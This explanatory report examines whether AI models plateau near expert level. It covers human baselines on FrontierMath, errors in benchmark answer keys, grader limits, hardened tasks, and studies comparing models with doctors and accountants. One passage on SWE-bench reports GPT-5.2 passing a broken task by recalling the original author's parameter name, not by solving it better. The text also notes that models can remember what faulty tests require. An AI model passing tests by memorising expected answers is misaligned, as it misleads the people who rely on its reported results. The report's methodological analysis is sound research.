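Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition at MIT in which about forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts competed in eight teams. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems and could use the internet but not generative AI. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%, and each problem it solved had also been solved by at least one team.

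Adjusting the human scores for the mix of difficulty in the full benchmark gives about 30% for the average team and 52% for all teams combined. The post puts the human baseline at 30–50% but expresses doubts about the method. Those doubts are justified, because the same adjustment predicts that o4-mini would score 37% on the full benchmark, when it actually scored 19%.

Time is a bigger problem, because a team of four or five people had about 20 person-hours in total, less than one per problem, for material that can take a researcher several hours. No team had an expert in all four advanced subjects, either. If some of the 23 problems had the kind of errors that Epoch AI later corrected, the human scores are too low for that reason as well.

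In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that less than 70% of FrontierMath was within reach of the models of the day, a finding listed in Epoch AI's *AI in math*. The next year's models went well past that:

| Model | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro, before the correction | 50% | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5, corrected version | 87% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra, corrected version | – | 97.6% |

The first row comes from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and the second from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI's 97.6% is 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI keeps private.

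OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and can see many of the problems and solutions, but this access doesn't explain the rise in scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could not see and 25% of those it could, and Claude Fable 5 comes from a competitor without that access.

By 2026 models had clearly passed what small teams can do in an afternoon, but Epoch AI has not measured a baseline for specialists with several days per problem, or for anyone on Tier 4. A high score also depends on someone having already solved the problem. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), GPT-6 Astra solved only 3% of 68 open problems.

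### What breadth proves

No mathematician knows the frontier of every field in FrontierMath, and nobody could specialize in all of the hundred or so subjects in Humanity's Last Exam. A model can therefore outscore every individual overall without being better than the best specialist in any subject, as in the example of the hydrologist and the entomologist. High scores across many subjects don't by themselves show that a model has surpassed the best human performance in any of them.

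GPQA's figures suggest how much breadth alone can raise an overall score. If the three sciences have equal weight, a specialist who scores 65% in their own field and 34% in the other two scores about 44% overall. A model that scores 65% in all three beats that specialist by 21 points, though it is no better at biology than a typical biologist.

With only three fields, an outstanding person could still keep up, since someone who scored 95% in their own field and 50% in the other two would also average 65%. With a hundred equally weighted subjects, the same person would average just over 50%. So the more subjects an exam covers, the easier it is for a model to beat every individual, and the weaker that result is as evidence of the model's depth in any one subject.

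This is why Epoch AI chose competition problems that needed less background or suited the participants' expertise. The Epoch post's author thought AI was very likely already superhuman in 2025 on the full benchmark, where breadth counted. But the competition removed most of AI's advantage from breadth, and o4-mini scored about the same as the average team.

None of these three exams compares a model with the best person in a field. GPQA compares models with ordinary specialists, and Humanity's Last Exam has no human score. FrontierMath comes closest, but its best human performers wrote the problems and so already know the answers. Breadth could also let a model solve problems that require combining two specialisms, but exams in which a single specialist writes each question rarely test this.

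### Models and people on one scale

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has tried to avoid relying on any single exam. It built on *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, which gives each model $m$ a capability $C_m$ and each benchmark $b$ a difficulty $D_b$ on the same scale. The predicted score is

$$\text{score}_{m,b}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}$$

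where $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Since models take overlapping sets of tests, the fit can rank two models that never took the same one.

In 2026 the Lab added groups of people to the data as if they were models, using human scores from published studies:

| Group | Capability | When models reached it |
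|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 2025 |
| Committee of domain experts | 2.97 | Not yet: the best model in the data had 2.81 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | Projected for October 2027 |

The best model in the data was GPT-5, so the lower two rows are out of date. The committee's position is based partly on the 35% result from the MIT competition, which Claude Fable 5 has far exceeded, though on a corrected version of the problems.

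The Lab acknowledges that most groups have only two to four scores, from studies with very different time limits, incentives and numbers of people. It removed eight of 38 benchmarks, mostly common-sense tests on which people do well and models have done poorly. With all 38 included, the average human ranked above the domain experts, because most of the average human's scores came from those common-sense tests, while the experts had taken difficult science exams. The Lab concludes that one scale can't fully describe both people and models, and is working on a version with several scales.

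Some of the inputs are weaker than they appear in the table. The committee's other score is how often finance experts agreed with each other, not how accurate they were. "Top performer" is based on two scores of 90%, the Olympiad medallist's on MATH and the top player's on GeoBench, a test of working out where a photograph was taken. The projection for October 2027 is therefore based on very little human data.

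The "domain expert" is also a composite of chemists who answered chemistry questions and physicists who answered physics questions. A model that reaches 2.54 has matched typical specialists in their own fields, so it has already surpassed what almost any individual could score on the whole set.

### What an exam leaves out

One reader objected to the Lab's labels because domain experts still have jobs. The Lab replied that its levels describe accuracy on closed-ended questions and do not mean that a model can replace anyone. Riemer and Peter make a similar point about the bar exam. A law graduate who passes will probably be a competent lawyer, because people who have the knowledge tend to have the other skills the job requires, but a model might pass and still be unable to counsel a nervous client. They also say that rising scores on Humanity's Last Exam only mean that models have got better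 at that kind of question. That claim is harder to accept now that models have proved new theorems.

Most obviously, these exams leave out long tasks. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the usual benchmark as a set of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that experts can do in several hours. A research project takes months, and a mistake in the first week can ruin the rest.

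Exams also measure reliability poorly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google researchers, tested models on questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four related prompts. The top five models got 96–98% right on single attempts, but their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across a family. Four independent attempts at 97% would all succeed about 89% of the time, so occasional slips would produce most of this drop. In work with hundreds of steps, such slips add up unless the model catches them.

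Exams also leave out unclear goals. Humanity's Last Exam bans open-ended questions and requires answers that experts accept as unambiguous, so that a computer can grade them. Much professional work begins with a client who doesn't know exactly what they want. Epoch AI suggests testing models where people already judge each other's work, such as by seeing whether an AI system can publish a law review article or win a best-paper award.

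Lastly, the exam supplies the question. For each FrontierMath problem, a mathematician has already found a question worth asking, established that it has a definite answer and put it in a form that a program can check. A researcher has to do all of that before starting on a solution, and may spend a year on a question that turns out to have no useful answer.

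## Whether tests written by experts can register better-than-expert answers

Answers earn credit on a test only if they match the official ones, and the experts who write those make mistakes. Suppose a test has 100 questions and ten of the official answers are wrong. A model that is always right scores about 90%, while one that repeats all of the experts' mistakes scores 100%. As models improved, their scores would level off near 90%, which would look like a plateau even if the last model were perfect.

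Let $e$ be the share of questions with a wrong official answer, $a$ a solver's accuracy on the sound questions, and $m$ how often the solver matches the wrong answers:

$$\text{score}=(1-e)\,a+e\,m$$

The last term can reverse a comparison between people and models. Specialists who learned from the same textbooks as the test writers may share some of their mistakes. With $e=10\%$, specialists who get 92% of the sound questions right and match 60% of the wrong answers in the key score 88.8%. A model that gets 97% of the sound questions right and matches 10% of the wrong answers scores 88.3%, slightly lower even though it is more accurate on the sound questions.

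### What audits of answer keys have found

For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts recheck 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of the whole exam is faulty. In virology, 57 of the 100 questions had errors. Ten leading models had all scored between 55% and 60% on that subject, which looked like a plateau. On the 43 sound questions, they scored between 86% and 93%, and Llama 3.1 405B rose from 16th place to joint first. The new scores are imprecise because they rest on so few questions, but the increase is too large to be chance.

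GPQA Diamond has held up better. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), 20 specialists, most of them with PhDs, reviewed worked solutions to the benchmark's 198 questions and disputed seven. They started from the official reasoning, which may have made them less likely to object.

Humanity's Last Exam has many more errors. FutureHouse, which builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, used such agents and human experts to check the chemistry and biology questions. It judged about 29% of the answers wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's original reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check the answer fully.

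The exam kept only questions that leading models got wrong. This filter probably made the problem worse, because a question with a wrong official answer nearly always passes it. Suppose 30 of 1,000 submitted questions have wrong official answers, and models solve 80% of the other 970. The filter then keeps 194 sound questions and about 30 faulty ones, so the error rate rises from 3% to 13%.

In *HLE-Verified* (2026), Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba rechecked all 2,500 public HLE questions. Outside experts judged each question, several frontier models attempted it eight times each, and in-house experts made the final decision. They passed 668 questions as released, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the worked solution, which doesn't affect scores. GPT-5.2's score rose from 14% to 52% on text questions whose wording or official answer changed, and from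 33% to 43% on all text questions.

These gains may be somewhat overstated. The reviewers treated it as a warning sign when models disagreed with the official answer, so they were more likely to catch an error that lowered models' scores than one where models gave the same wrong answer.

In mathematics, AI found errors that people had missed. Earlier human reviews had found faults in about one in 20 FrontierMath problems, according to Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the total came to 42%. The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 128 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1 to 3, and 19 of the 50 in Tier 4, as corrected or removed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1,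 old)* also describes an automatic grading fault, found in January 2026, on a problem that GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had solved.

### Software tests that require the author's solution

In programming, software tests take the place of an answer key. SWE-bench Verified gives a model a real bug report and the unrepaired code. The model's change must pass hidden tests that came with the original repair. Progress had slowed by February 2026, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. One task's tests require a function called `get_annotation`, a name that is not in the bug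 report, so a correct repair that uses any other name fails.

GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, the model recalled a parameter, `edit_only`, from the software's published history. It passed that task by knowing what the original programmer had chosen rather than by finding a better repair.

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the test's 731 tasks are broken. An automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents examined these under human supervision and judged 200 to be broken. A separate review with five engineers per task put the number at 249.

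The table shows how high a perfect solver could score on each test if every fault cost a point:

| Test | Faulty or disputed | Perfect solver's score | A leading model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 7 of 198 | 96.5% | 96.3% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, before correction | 128 of 300 | 57% | 50% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, before correction | 19 of 50 | 62% | 38% |
| SWE-bench Verified | about 82 of 500 | 84% | 80.9% |
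| SWE-Bench Pro | about 30% | 70% | 80.3% |

The GPQA score is for GPT-6 Astra and comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*. If the seven disputed answers are wrong, that test can no longer measure any improvement. The last row shows that these limits are approximate. Some broken tasks have tests that accept incomplete work, and a model can also guess or remember what a faulty test requires. A perfect solver could likewise score above 62% on the old FrontierMath Tier 4 if some of the errors left the official answer unchanged.

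### Finding bad questions from the pattern of answers

Models' results on a test can show where its answers are wrong. On a sound question, models with higher overall scores should be right more often. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, flagged questions that break this pattern in nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of them. A few errors can distort a ranking. The paper also reports that about 5% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, are invalid, and that correcting them moved the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

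The same idea works on exams written for people. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reviewed every question that at most one model had answered correctly and found two wrong official answers among the 25 multiple-choice questions on a high-school statistics exam.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, test directly for the false ceiling. They model the chance that a model of ability $\theta$ matches the official answer as

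$$P=c+(d-c)\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b)\big)$$

The part with $\sigma$ is the curve that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab fitted to whole benchmarks, with $b$ for difficulty and $a$ for sharpness. Very weak models match the official answer with probability $c$ and very strong ones with probability $d$. For each question, Land and Bikel fit the responses of 114 models twice, once with $d=1$ and once with $d=0$. If $d=0$ fits better, models agree with the official answer less as they get stronger, which suggests that the answer is wrong. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% were mislabelled. But GPT-5.4 produced the labels for this check by combining several models' judgements, so the check could miss a misconception common to all strong models.

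Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a model that predicts which answers people prefer, agreed with 78% of the wrong labels in the tests, compared with 38% for similar models. Its training data may have overlapped with the tests, or its developers may have tuned it to them.

### When a person grades the answer

Advice, essays and designs have no answer key, so researchers often ask people which of two answers is better. Suppose a model's answer is always better than an expert's, and graders recognise the better answer 80% of the time. The model wins 80% of the comparisons, and still wins 80% if its answers improve in ways the graders can't see. If the graders can't follow either answer and choose at random, the model wins 50%, as it would if it were equal to the expert. If the better answer contradicts something the graders believe, the model wins less than half. A model well above expert level could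 therefore appear to have stopped improving at that level.

The rate at which graders agree gives a rough estimate of the highest possible score. If each grader independently recognises the better answer with probability $p$, two graders agree with probability $A=p^2+(1-p)^2$, which gives

$$p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2A-1}}{2}$$

If two graders agree 68% of the time, even a model whose answers are always better wins only 80% of single-grader comparisons. A majority vote of three such graders raises this to about 90%. More graders don't help if they share a misconception.

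Recchia and colleagues' work on medical questions shows how hard it can be to tell who is right. They selected 319 questions from MedQA, a set of exam questions for doctors, so that a GPT-4 model disagreed with the official answer on 80% of them. Two clinicians answered each question after reading the model's reasoning. They could search the internet and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. On 97 questions, neither clinician chose the official answer. Either the official answer or both clinicians could have been wrong. Most of the clinicians practised in Britain, while the exam assumes American standards.

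The clinicians may also have found the model's reasoning persuasive. One of them, who answered every question, agreed with the model on 69% of the first 149. After the researchers disclosed that the model did poorly on these questions, this clinician's agreement fell to 58%. The other clinicians' agreement did not change noticeably. So what a grader has heard about a model can affect its score, at least for some graders.

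Expert scoring guides can penalise a better answer too. If a guide lists ten steps and a better plan makes two of them unnecessary, the better plan scores 80%, while the guide author's own plan scores 100%. Land and Bikel found a similar problem in preference tests, where an answer that follows a formal rule is sometimes labelled better than one that does what the user wanted.

Experts can sometimes follow very advanced answers if they have enough time. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* reports that a panel met at Harvard for two days to grade research-level proofs by AI systems, and that such grading usually takes half a year or more per proof. The panel accepted proofs with minor, easily repaired flaws. A few proofs were borderline, which left the final scores slightly uncertain.

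### Tasks hardened until models fail

Faulty answer keys and limited graders make strong models look weaker than they are. The way companies write new tasks can make models look stronger than they are, because authors often revise a task until current models fail it, which can also make it unreasonably hard for people.

Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce tests and training data for AI, noticed this in its own accounting tasks. Barton (2026) explains in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* that the task writers were trying to stump models. As a result, the tasks came to include realistic but hard-to-spot requirements that built on one another, so overlooking a single number could ruin the score. The writers expected a junior accountant to score only 30% and a mid-level one 55%. The licensed accountants who took simplified versions averaged about 37%.

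If a task has 20 requirements, a careful person who meets each with 95% probability meets all of them only 36% of the time, while a model that meets each with 99.5% probability does so 90% of the time. The model is better at the task, but the large gap in success rates comes from small differences in attention to detail and is weak evidence of better professional judgement. Accountants taking the test also worked without the colleagues and prior knowledge of the client that help them avoid such mistakes.

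As with Humanity's Last Exam, hardening tasks against particular models mainly lowers those models' scores. Later models can recover, but the tasks stay just as hard for people. Barton reports that some tasks now take many experts tens of hours to build, so that one person could not complete them without similar time and help. Barton considers this trend sensible for measuring economic value, since cars are useful because people cannot run at 60 miles an hour. But a low score from one hurried professional is a poor baseline for judging whether models stop at the human level. A fair comparison would be a team with as much time as the tasks took to build.

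### Designs with room above the experts

Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that researchers by convention call a problem solved once a system working alone beats a human baseline. Researchers have therefore had little reason to build tests that go much beyond that baseline.

*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scale with no fixed top. If a share $p$ of the world's population would succeed at a task, the task's level is $-\log_B p$. With $B=10$, one person in ten succeeds at level 1 and one in 100,000 at level 5. Just below level 10, the expected number of people worldwide who could succeed falls to one. The upper end is weakly supported because the data come largely from school and general ability tests, and a language model extrapolates from the people who took them to the whole world.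 The scale also measures how rare an ability is, which isn't the same as how deep it is. For example, few people can read Palmyrene because few have studied it.

A better scale still needs tasks that can register answers better than an expert's. Four designs can do this, each at some cost in realism:

| Design | Why experts don't set the limit | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that are hard to solve but easy to check | Nobody has to know the solution beforehand | Someone must first state the problem exactly |
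| Continuous scores, such as a program's speed | Any improvement on the human record raises the score | One number has to stand for quality |
| Direct contests | A stronger player keeps winning more often | Most work has no opponent, fixed rules or clear winner |
| Predictions | Later events supply the answer | Much professional work makes no clear, dated prediction |

Open mathematical problems fit the first design well. For FrontierMath Erdős, a program checks proofs written in Lean, a formal language for mathematics. A valid proof solves the original problem only if the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. Epoch AI used AI to write 18 of the 68 statements and warns that errors may remain. Failures are also hard to interpret, because nobody knows which problems are within reach. And a test cannot distinguish between models if nearly all of them score close to zero.

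Continuous scores avoid that difficulty by giving credit for partial progress. Epoch AI recommends tests such as AlgoTune, which measures how much a model can speed up numerical programs. A program twice as fast as the best human version gets a better score, and scores can keep improving until a program uses the least computation the problem requires. That limit may be far away or unknown. But the fastest program may be impossible for colleagues to maintain, and a speed score doesn't measure maintainability.

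In contests such as chess, programs can keep improving long after they have passed the best person. Under the usual rating formula, a lead of 400 points means an expected score of 91%, and a lead of 800 points means 99%. When a program wins nearly every game against people, games against other programs can still show which is stronger. Epoch AI also suggests long series of games such as Magic: The Gathering, because people get good at a game over many rounds. Contests with judges, such as a short-story prize, are closer to ordinary work but are again limited by the abilities of human graders.

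Forecast accuracy has a limit because some events are partly random. A common measure is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. If an event has a 70% chance, a perfect forecaster says 70% and still has an expected penalty of $0.7\times0.3^2+0.3\times0.7^2=0.21$. Nobody knows the lowest achievable penalty for real political or economic questions. If a model scores the same as the best human forecasters, it may have plateaued at the human level, or both may be close to the best possible score.

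## Head-to-head studies against credentialed professionals

The most direct way to compare models with professionals is to give both the same work. Researchers did this with doctors, accountants and other office professionals in 2025 and 2026, and the models did better in most of the studies. How strong this evidence is on whether models plateau near expert performance depends on who took part and the conditions they worked under.

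### What makes a comparison fair

Many human baselines are poor. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues, which found that studies often used small or convenience samples of people, gave people and models different questions, and did not measure uncertainty.

A convenience sample is whoever the researchers could easily recruit, such as graduate students, colleagues or paid volunteers from the web. Their scores are weak evidence of how well members of a profession would perform. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) cite the same review in *STREAM (ChemBio)* when making a related complaint, that companies sometimes call a model "above human average" without saying how expert the human participants were.

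Differences between the questions given to humans and to models are easy to miss. For its report on o3, OpenAI turned a multiple-choice biology test into open-ended questions to make it harder and more realistic. Human scores on the original test would then be too high to compare fairly with the model's. Someone who knows half the answers and guesses among four options on the rest would score 62.5% on average on the multiple-choice version, but 50% on the open-ended one.

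Uncertainty matters because professionals are expensive, so they usually answer few questions. If a person would solve a share $p$ of all such cases in the long run, their score on $n$ cases has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The score of a doctor who would solve half of all cases has a standard error of about eight percentage points on 36 cases, so 42% or 58% would be unremarkable.

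McCaslin and colleagues drew on 23 experts to write a reporting standard for tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, and most of it applies to other fields. A report that uses a human baseline should describe how the researchers recruited participants and elicited their performance, how well the participants did, and how their test differed from the model's. The description of elicitation should include pay, time and tools. Professionals who earn the same for careless and careful answers have little reason to spend another hour on them, and a test without reference books, search engines or colleagues mainly measures what they remember. If people grade the answers, the report should describe the graders and how often they agreed. The standard covers only reporting, so a study with a weak baseline can still meet it in full.

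Even a fair comparison seldom tests a ceiling at the top of a profession, because small studies rarely include the best people. If researchers pick $n$ members of a profession at random, the best of them will on average stand at the $n/(n+1)$ point of the whole profession, and the chance that at least one belongs to the top 1% is $1-0.99^n$:

| People tested | Expected rank of the best one | Chance that someone from the top 1% took part |
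|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67th percentile | 2% |
| 12 | 92nd percentile | 11% |
| 21 | 95th percentile | 19% |
| 299 | 99.7th percentile | 95% |

Real participants are volunteers, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Still, a model that beats all 12 professionals in a study probably outperforms most of the profession, though the study may not have included any of the profession's leading members.

### Diagnosis, one question at a time

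In most medical tests, the solver gets a summary of all the relevant findings, whereas a practising doctor starts with a complaint and has to work out what to ask. Microsoft's study, published in *Science* in October 2026, was designed to test that skill too. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and earlier results.

They took 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had published between 2017 and 2025. The journal picks such cases because they are difficult and instructive. The diagnoses range from Covid-19 pneumonia to low blood sugar in a newborn caused by a teratoma, a type of tumour. Each case runs as follows:

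1. The doctor or AI system reads two or three sentences, such as that a woman of 29 is in hospital with a sore throat and with swelling and bleeding around a tonsil, and that antibiotics have not helped.
2. It may then ask about the patient's history or examination, or order a specific test.
3. A separate language model, the Gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only in reply to a question or order that would uncover it.
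4. The doctor or system continues until it commits to one final diagnosis.

At first, the Gatekeeper replied "Not Available" to requests for tests that the published case didn't mention. That reply hinted that the solver was on the wrong track, so the researchers had the Gatekeeper invent plausible results that fitted the case instead. Physicians checked 508 of its replies, flagged eight as potentially problematic and concluded that none gave away the diagnosis.

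Another language model graded the final diagnosis against the published one on a five-point scale. A score of four or five counted as correct and meant that the patient's treatment would have been largely the same. Microsoft's physicians regraded 112 of the diagnoses and disagreed with this model on five, four of which they thought it had graded too strictly.

The human participants were 21 physicians from the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years' experience. Seventeen were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. They used the same Gatekeeper through a text chat. The AI systems included ordinary language models and MAI-DxO, a Microsoft program that has one language model play five members of a medical panel. For example, one member ranks the most likely diagnoses, another argues against the leading one, and a third looks for cheaper tests.

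| Solver | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of visits and tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average physician | 20% | $2,963 |
| Most accurate physician | 41% | – |
| GPT-4o | 49% | $2,745 |
| o3 | 79% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, with a budget | 80% | $2,397 |
| MAI-DxO using o3, set for accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The physicians worked only on the 56 most recent cases, while the table gives the systems' scores on all 304. The systems tended to do better on those 56, so this mismatch doesn't explain the gap. Most of the 56 appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models can't have memorised them.

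The budgeted version of the AI spent less than the doctors did, so ordering more tests does not by itself explain the AI's lead. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Plain o3 settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan and other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests and reached the right diagnosis for $795. Still, the panel added little to accuracy when it used o3, and nearly all of the lead over the doctors came from the language model itself.

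The doctors' working conditions were a bigger problem. They could not use search engines, reference sites or language models, partly because a search might have found the published cases and their answers. They had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible, which encouraged speed. They averaged under 12 minutes per case.

The version in *Science* tested how much the missing references mattered. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, a Korean news report, gives scores of 22% for generalists without references, 36% for doctors who could use textbooks and the internet, and 83% for MAI-DxO. The lack of references therefore hurt the doctors considerably but accounted for less than a quarter of the original gap. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) uses the fairer comparison, with doctors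 who had references, and describes the tool as more than twice as accurate as general physicians.

The most accurate physician scored 41% in the 2025 results, probably on about 36 cases, so chance could have moved the score by about eight points in either direction. If references had helped this doctor by the same proportion as they seem to have helped the average, from 22% to 36%, the score would have been about 67%, still well short of the system's 83%. This rough estimate suggests that the system would have beaten every generalist in the study even if they could have used references.

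### Generalists on specialists' cases

The strongest objection to the Microsoft study is that its doctors were internists or general practitioners, whereas in a real hospital specialists or a team would handle cases this difficult. 박 reports that the technology site TechCrunch made this point. A family doctor who suspects a rare cancer sends the patient to an oncologist and isn't expected to name the exact type.

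Nori and colleagues concede that no single doctor could be expected to master the full range of these cases. They write that frontier models combine a generalist's range with specialists' depth, and they ask whether the right comparison is an individual doctor or a whole hospital team.

Testing whether models plateau near expert performance requires comparing them with both generalists and specialists. Beating generalists across all of medicine is further evidence of breadth, which the exams had already shown. To show depth, researchers would have to compare models with cardiologists on heart cases and with infectious disease specialists on infections, and let the specialists use their usual references.

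On these cases, a system can match a whole hospital's accuracy but never exceed it, because the official diagnosis is the one that the treating doctors or their laboratory colleagues eventually worked out. The hospital staff had days or weeks and could examine the patient. A system could improve on the hospital only by being faster or cheaper, or by needing fewer tests.

Microsoft also tested the system on records of patients admitted through American emergency departments. The system was right in 80% of these cases and the doctors in 47%. These cases are more typical and depend less on knowledge of rare diseases, so the result partly addresses the objection. The gap shrank from 47 percentage points on the journal cases to 33, as one would expect if the journal cases had put generalists at a special disadvantage, but it remained large.

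The system did slightly worse on the ordinary cases than on the famously hard ones. One possible reason is that the journal publishes cases with firmly established diagnoses, while the final diagnosis in an everyday hospital record may be vague or wrong. If so, 80% could be close to the highest achievable score.

Every patient in the journal cases was also ill, so those cases can't show how often the system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. A doctor who suspects something rare in every patient would do well on them but cause a lot of harm in a clinic. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. After Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the *Science* results, 박 reported that the company had begun a clinical study with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, involving patients in its emergency department and wards.

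### Real emergency patients

Researchers at the same hospital and Harvard Medical School had already compared a model with doctors on real patients' records. Their study, published in *Science* in April 2026, used a preview of o1, an OpenAI model from 2024. The model and two experienced attending physicians gave second opinions on randomly chosen emergency patients, based on the patients' records. Two other attending physicians graded the opinions without knowing who or what had written them.

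The model's lead was clearest at triage, when a patient has just arrived and little information is available. The magazine Reason reports that the model gave the exact diagnosis or a very close one in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50% for the two doctors. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) gives the number of patients as 76, so the model was exactly right or very close for 51 of them and the better doctor for 42.

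The model's lead of nine patients, or 12 percentage points, is modest. If the two scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about eight points, and a difference this large could arise by chance about one time in seven even if the model and the doctor were equally good. Both judged the same patients, so a case-by-case comparison might give a firmer result. This part of the study is good evidence that the model was at least as accurate as an experienced hospital doctor reading the same notes. It provides hardly any evidence about the best diagnosticians, because the better of two doctors would, on average, rank at only the 67th percentile of the profession.

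The conditions also suited the model in one respect, because it worked only from text, as TechSpot notes. The doctors had the same text, so the comparison was even, but doctors in an emergency room also notice how a patient looks, moves and breathes. A second opinion from the notes doesn't test that skill, and it can draw on such observations only if the treating doctor wrote them down.

The gaps were wider in the parts of the study that used prepared cases. In lists of possible diagnoses, o1 included the right one 78% of the time, compared with about 30% for physicians. On five case descriptions that asked what to do next, o1 averaged 89% and physicians averaged 34%. With only five descriptions, a single unusual one could have moved these averages a lot.

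Physicians with access to GPT-4 did only slightly better on those five cases, at 41%. Margondai and colleagues report that teams like these often do worse than the stronger partner alone, although most of the experiments they draw on used older and simpler AI systems. For now, the performance of a doctor with a chatbot isn't a reliable proxy for that of a top doctor.

The most careful comparisons are in medicine, and the models outperformed the doctors in them. The model's lead was 33 to 47 points over generalists in Microsoft's study and 12 to 17 points over the two attending physicians in the Boston study. The Boston study tested a much older model, so differences between the doctors don't fully explain the gap between the two results. Neither study compared the model with a leading specialist in the disease each case involved.

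### Twelve accountants and a month-end close

In accounting, a model outperformed licensed professionals and scored too high for the test to measure the full size of its lead. Barton, a researcher at Mercor, hired 12 licensed accountants with an average of about five and a half years' experience. They worked on four realistic month-end closes, in which a company's accountants settle its books for the month. Each task required them to search the company's files for the right figures, do the calculations and deliver a table of results. Their scores were based on a list of criteria.

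The accountants averaged about 37%, with individual attempts ranging from 0% to about 90%. Most attempts took between 30 minutes and three hours. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts, beating even the best accountant, and took less than ten minutes each time.

Model scores kept rising after they passed the human average. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored close to zero, and even the best models were below the accountants' average until OpenAI's o3 passed it in spring 2025. GPT-5 reached about 69% later that year, and several recent models score at or near 100%. Some cheaper and open models, such as Qwen3.5-122B, still score below the accountants.

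The 20 perfect attempts are limited evidence of reliability, because a model that succeeds 86% of the time would still get 20 out of 20 about 5% of the time. Most of the attempts were also repetitions of the same four tasks, so they are better evidence that the model is consistent on these four closes than that it could manage any close. The accountants still fell far short on the same tasks.

Several reasons for the accountants' low scores have little to do with accounting skill. The authors had made the tasks harder for models, and one of them said the traps were realistic but "the conditions and the scoring are what drove the results". Barton adds that the tasks mostly tested searching files, watching details and following instructions closely, which are the things models do best. They did not test client communication, asking the right questions or building knowledge of a company over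 time.

Barton calculates that Claude Opus 5 cost $0.21 for each criterion it met and the accountants cost $10.35, or 49 times as much. Much of this ratio repeats the difference in accuracy, because meeting fewer criteria raises the cost per criterion.

Mercor also has an interest in the result, because if existing tests are too easy for models, AI developers need to buy harder ones. But the company had to abandon its original plan to measure how much AI helps accountants, because the models alone scored perfectly. Barton says the company considered not publishing because it feared people would misread the findings. His post openly describes the tasks' weaknesses, which makes selective reporting less of a worry, though outside researchers would still need to repeat the study with their own tasks.

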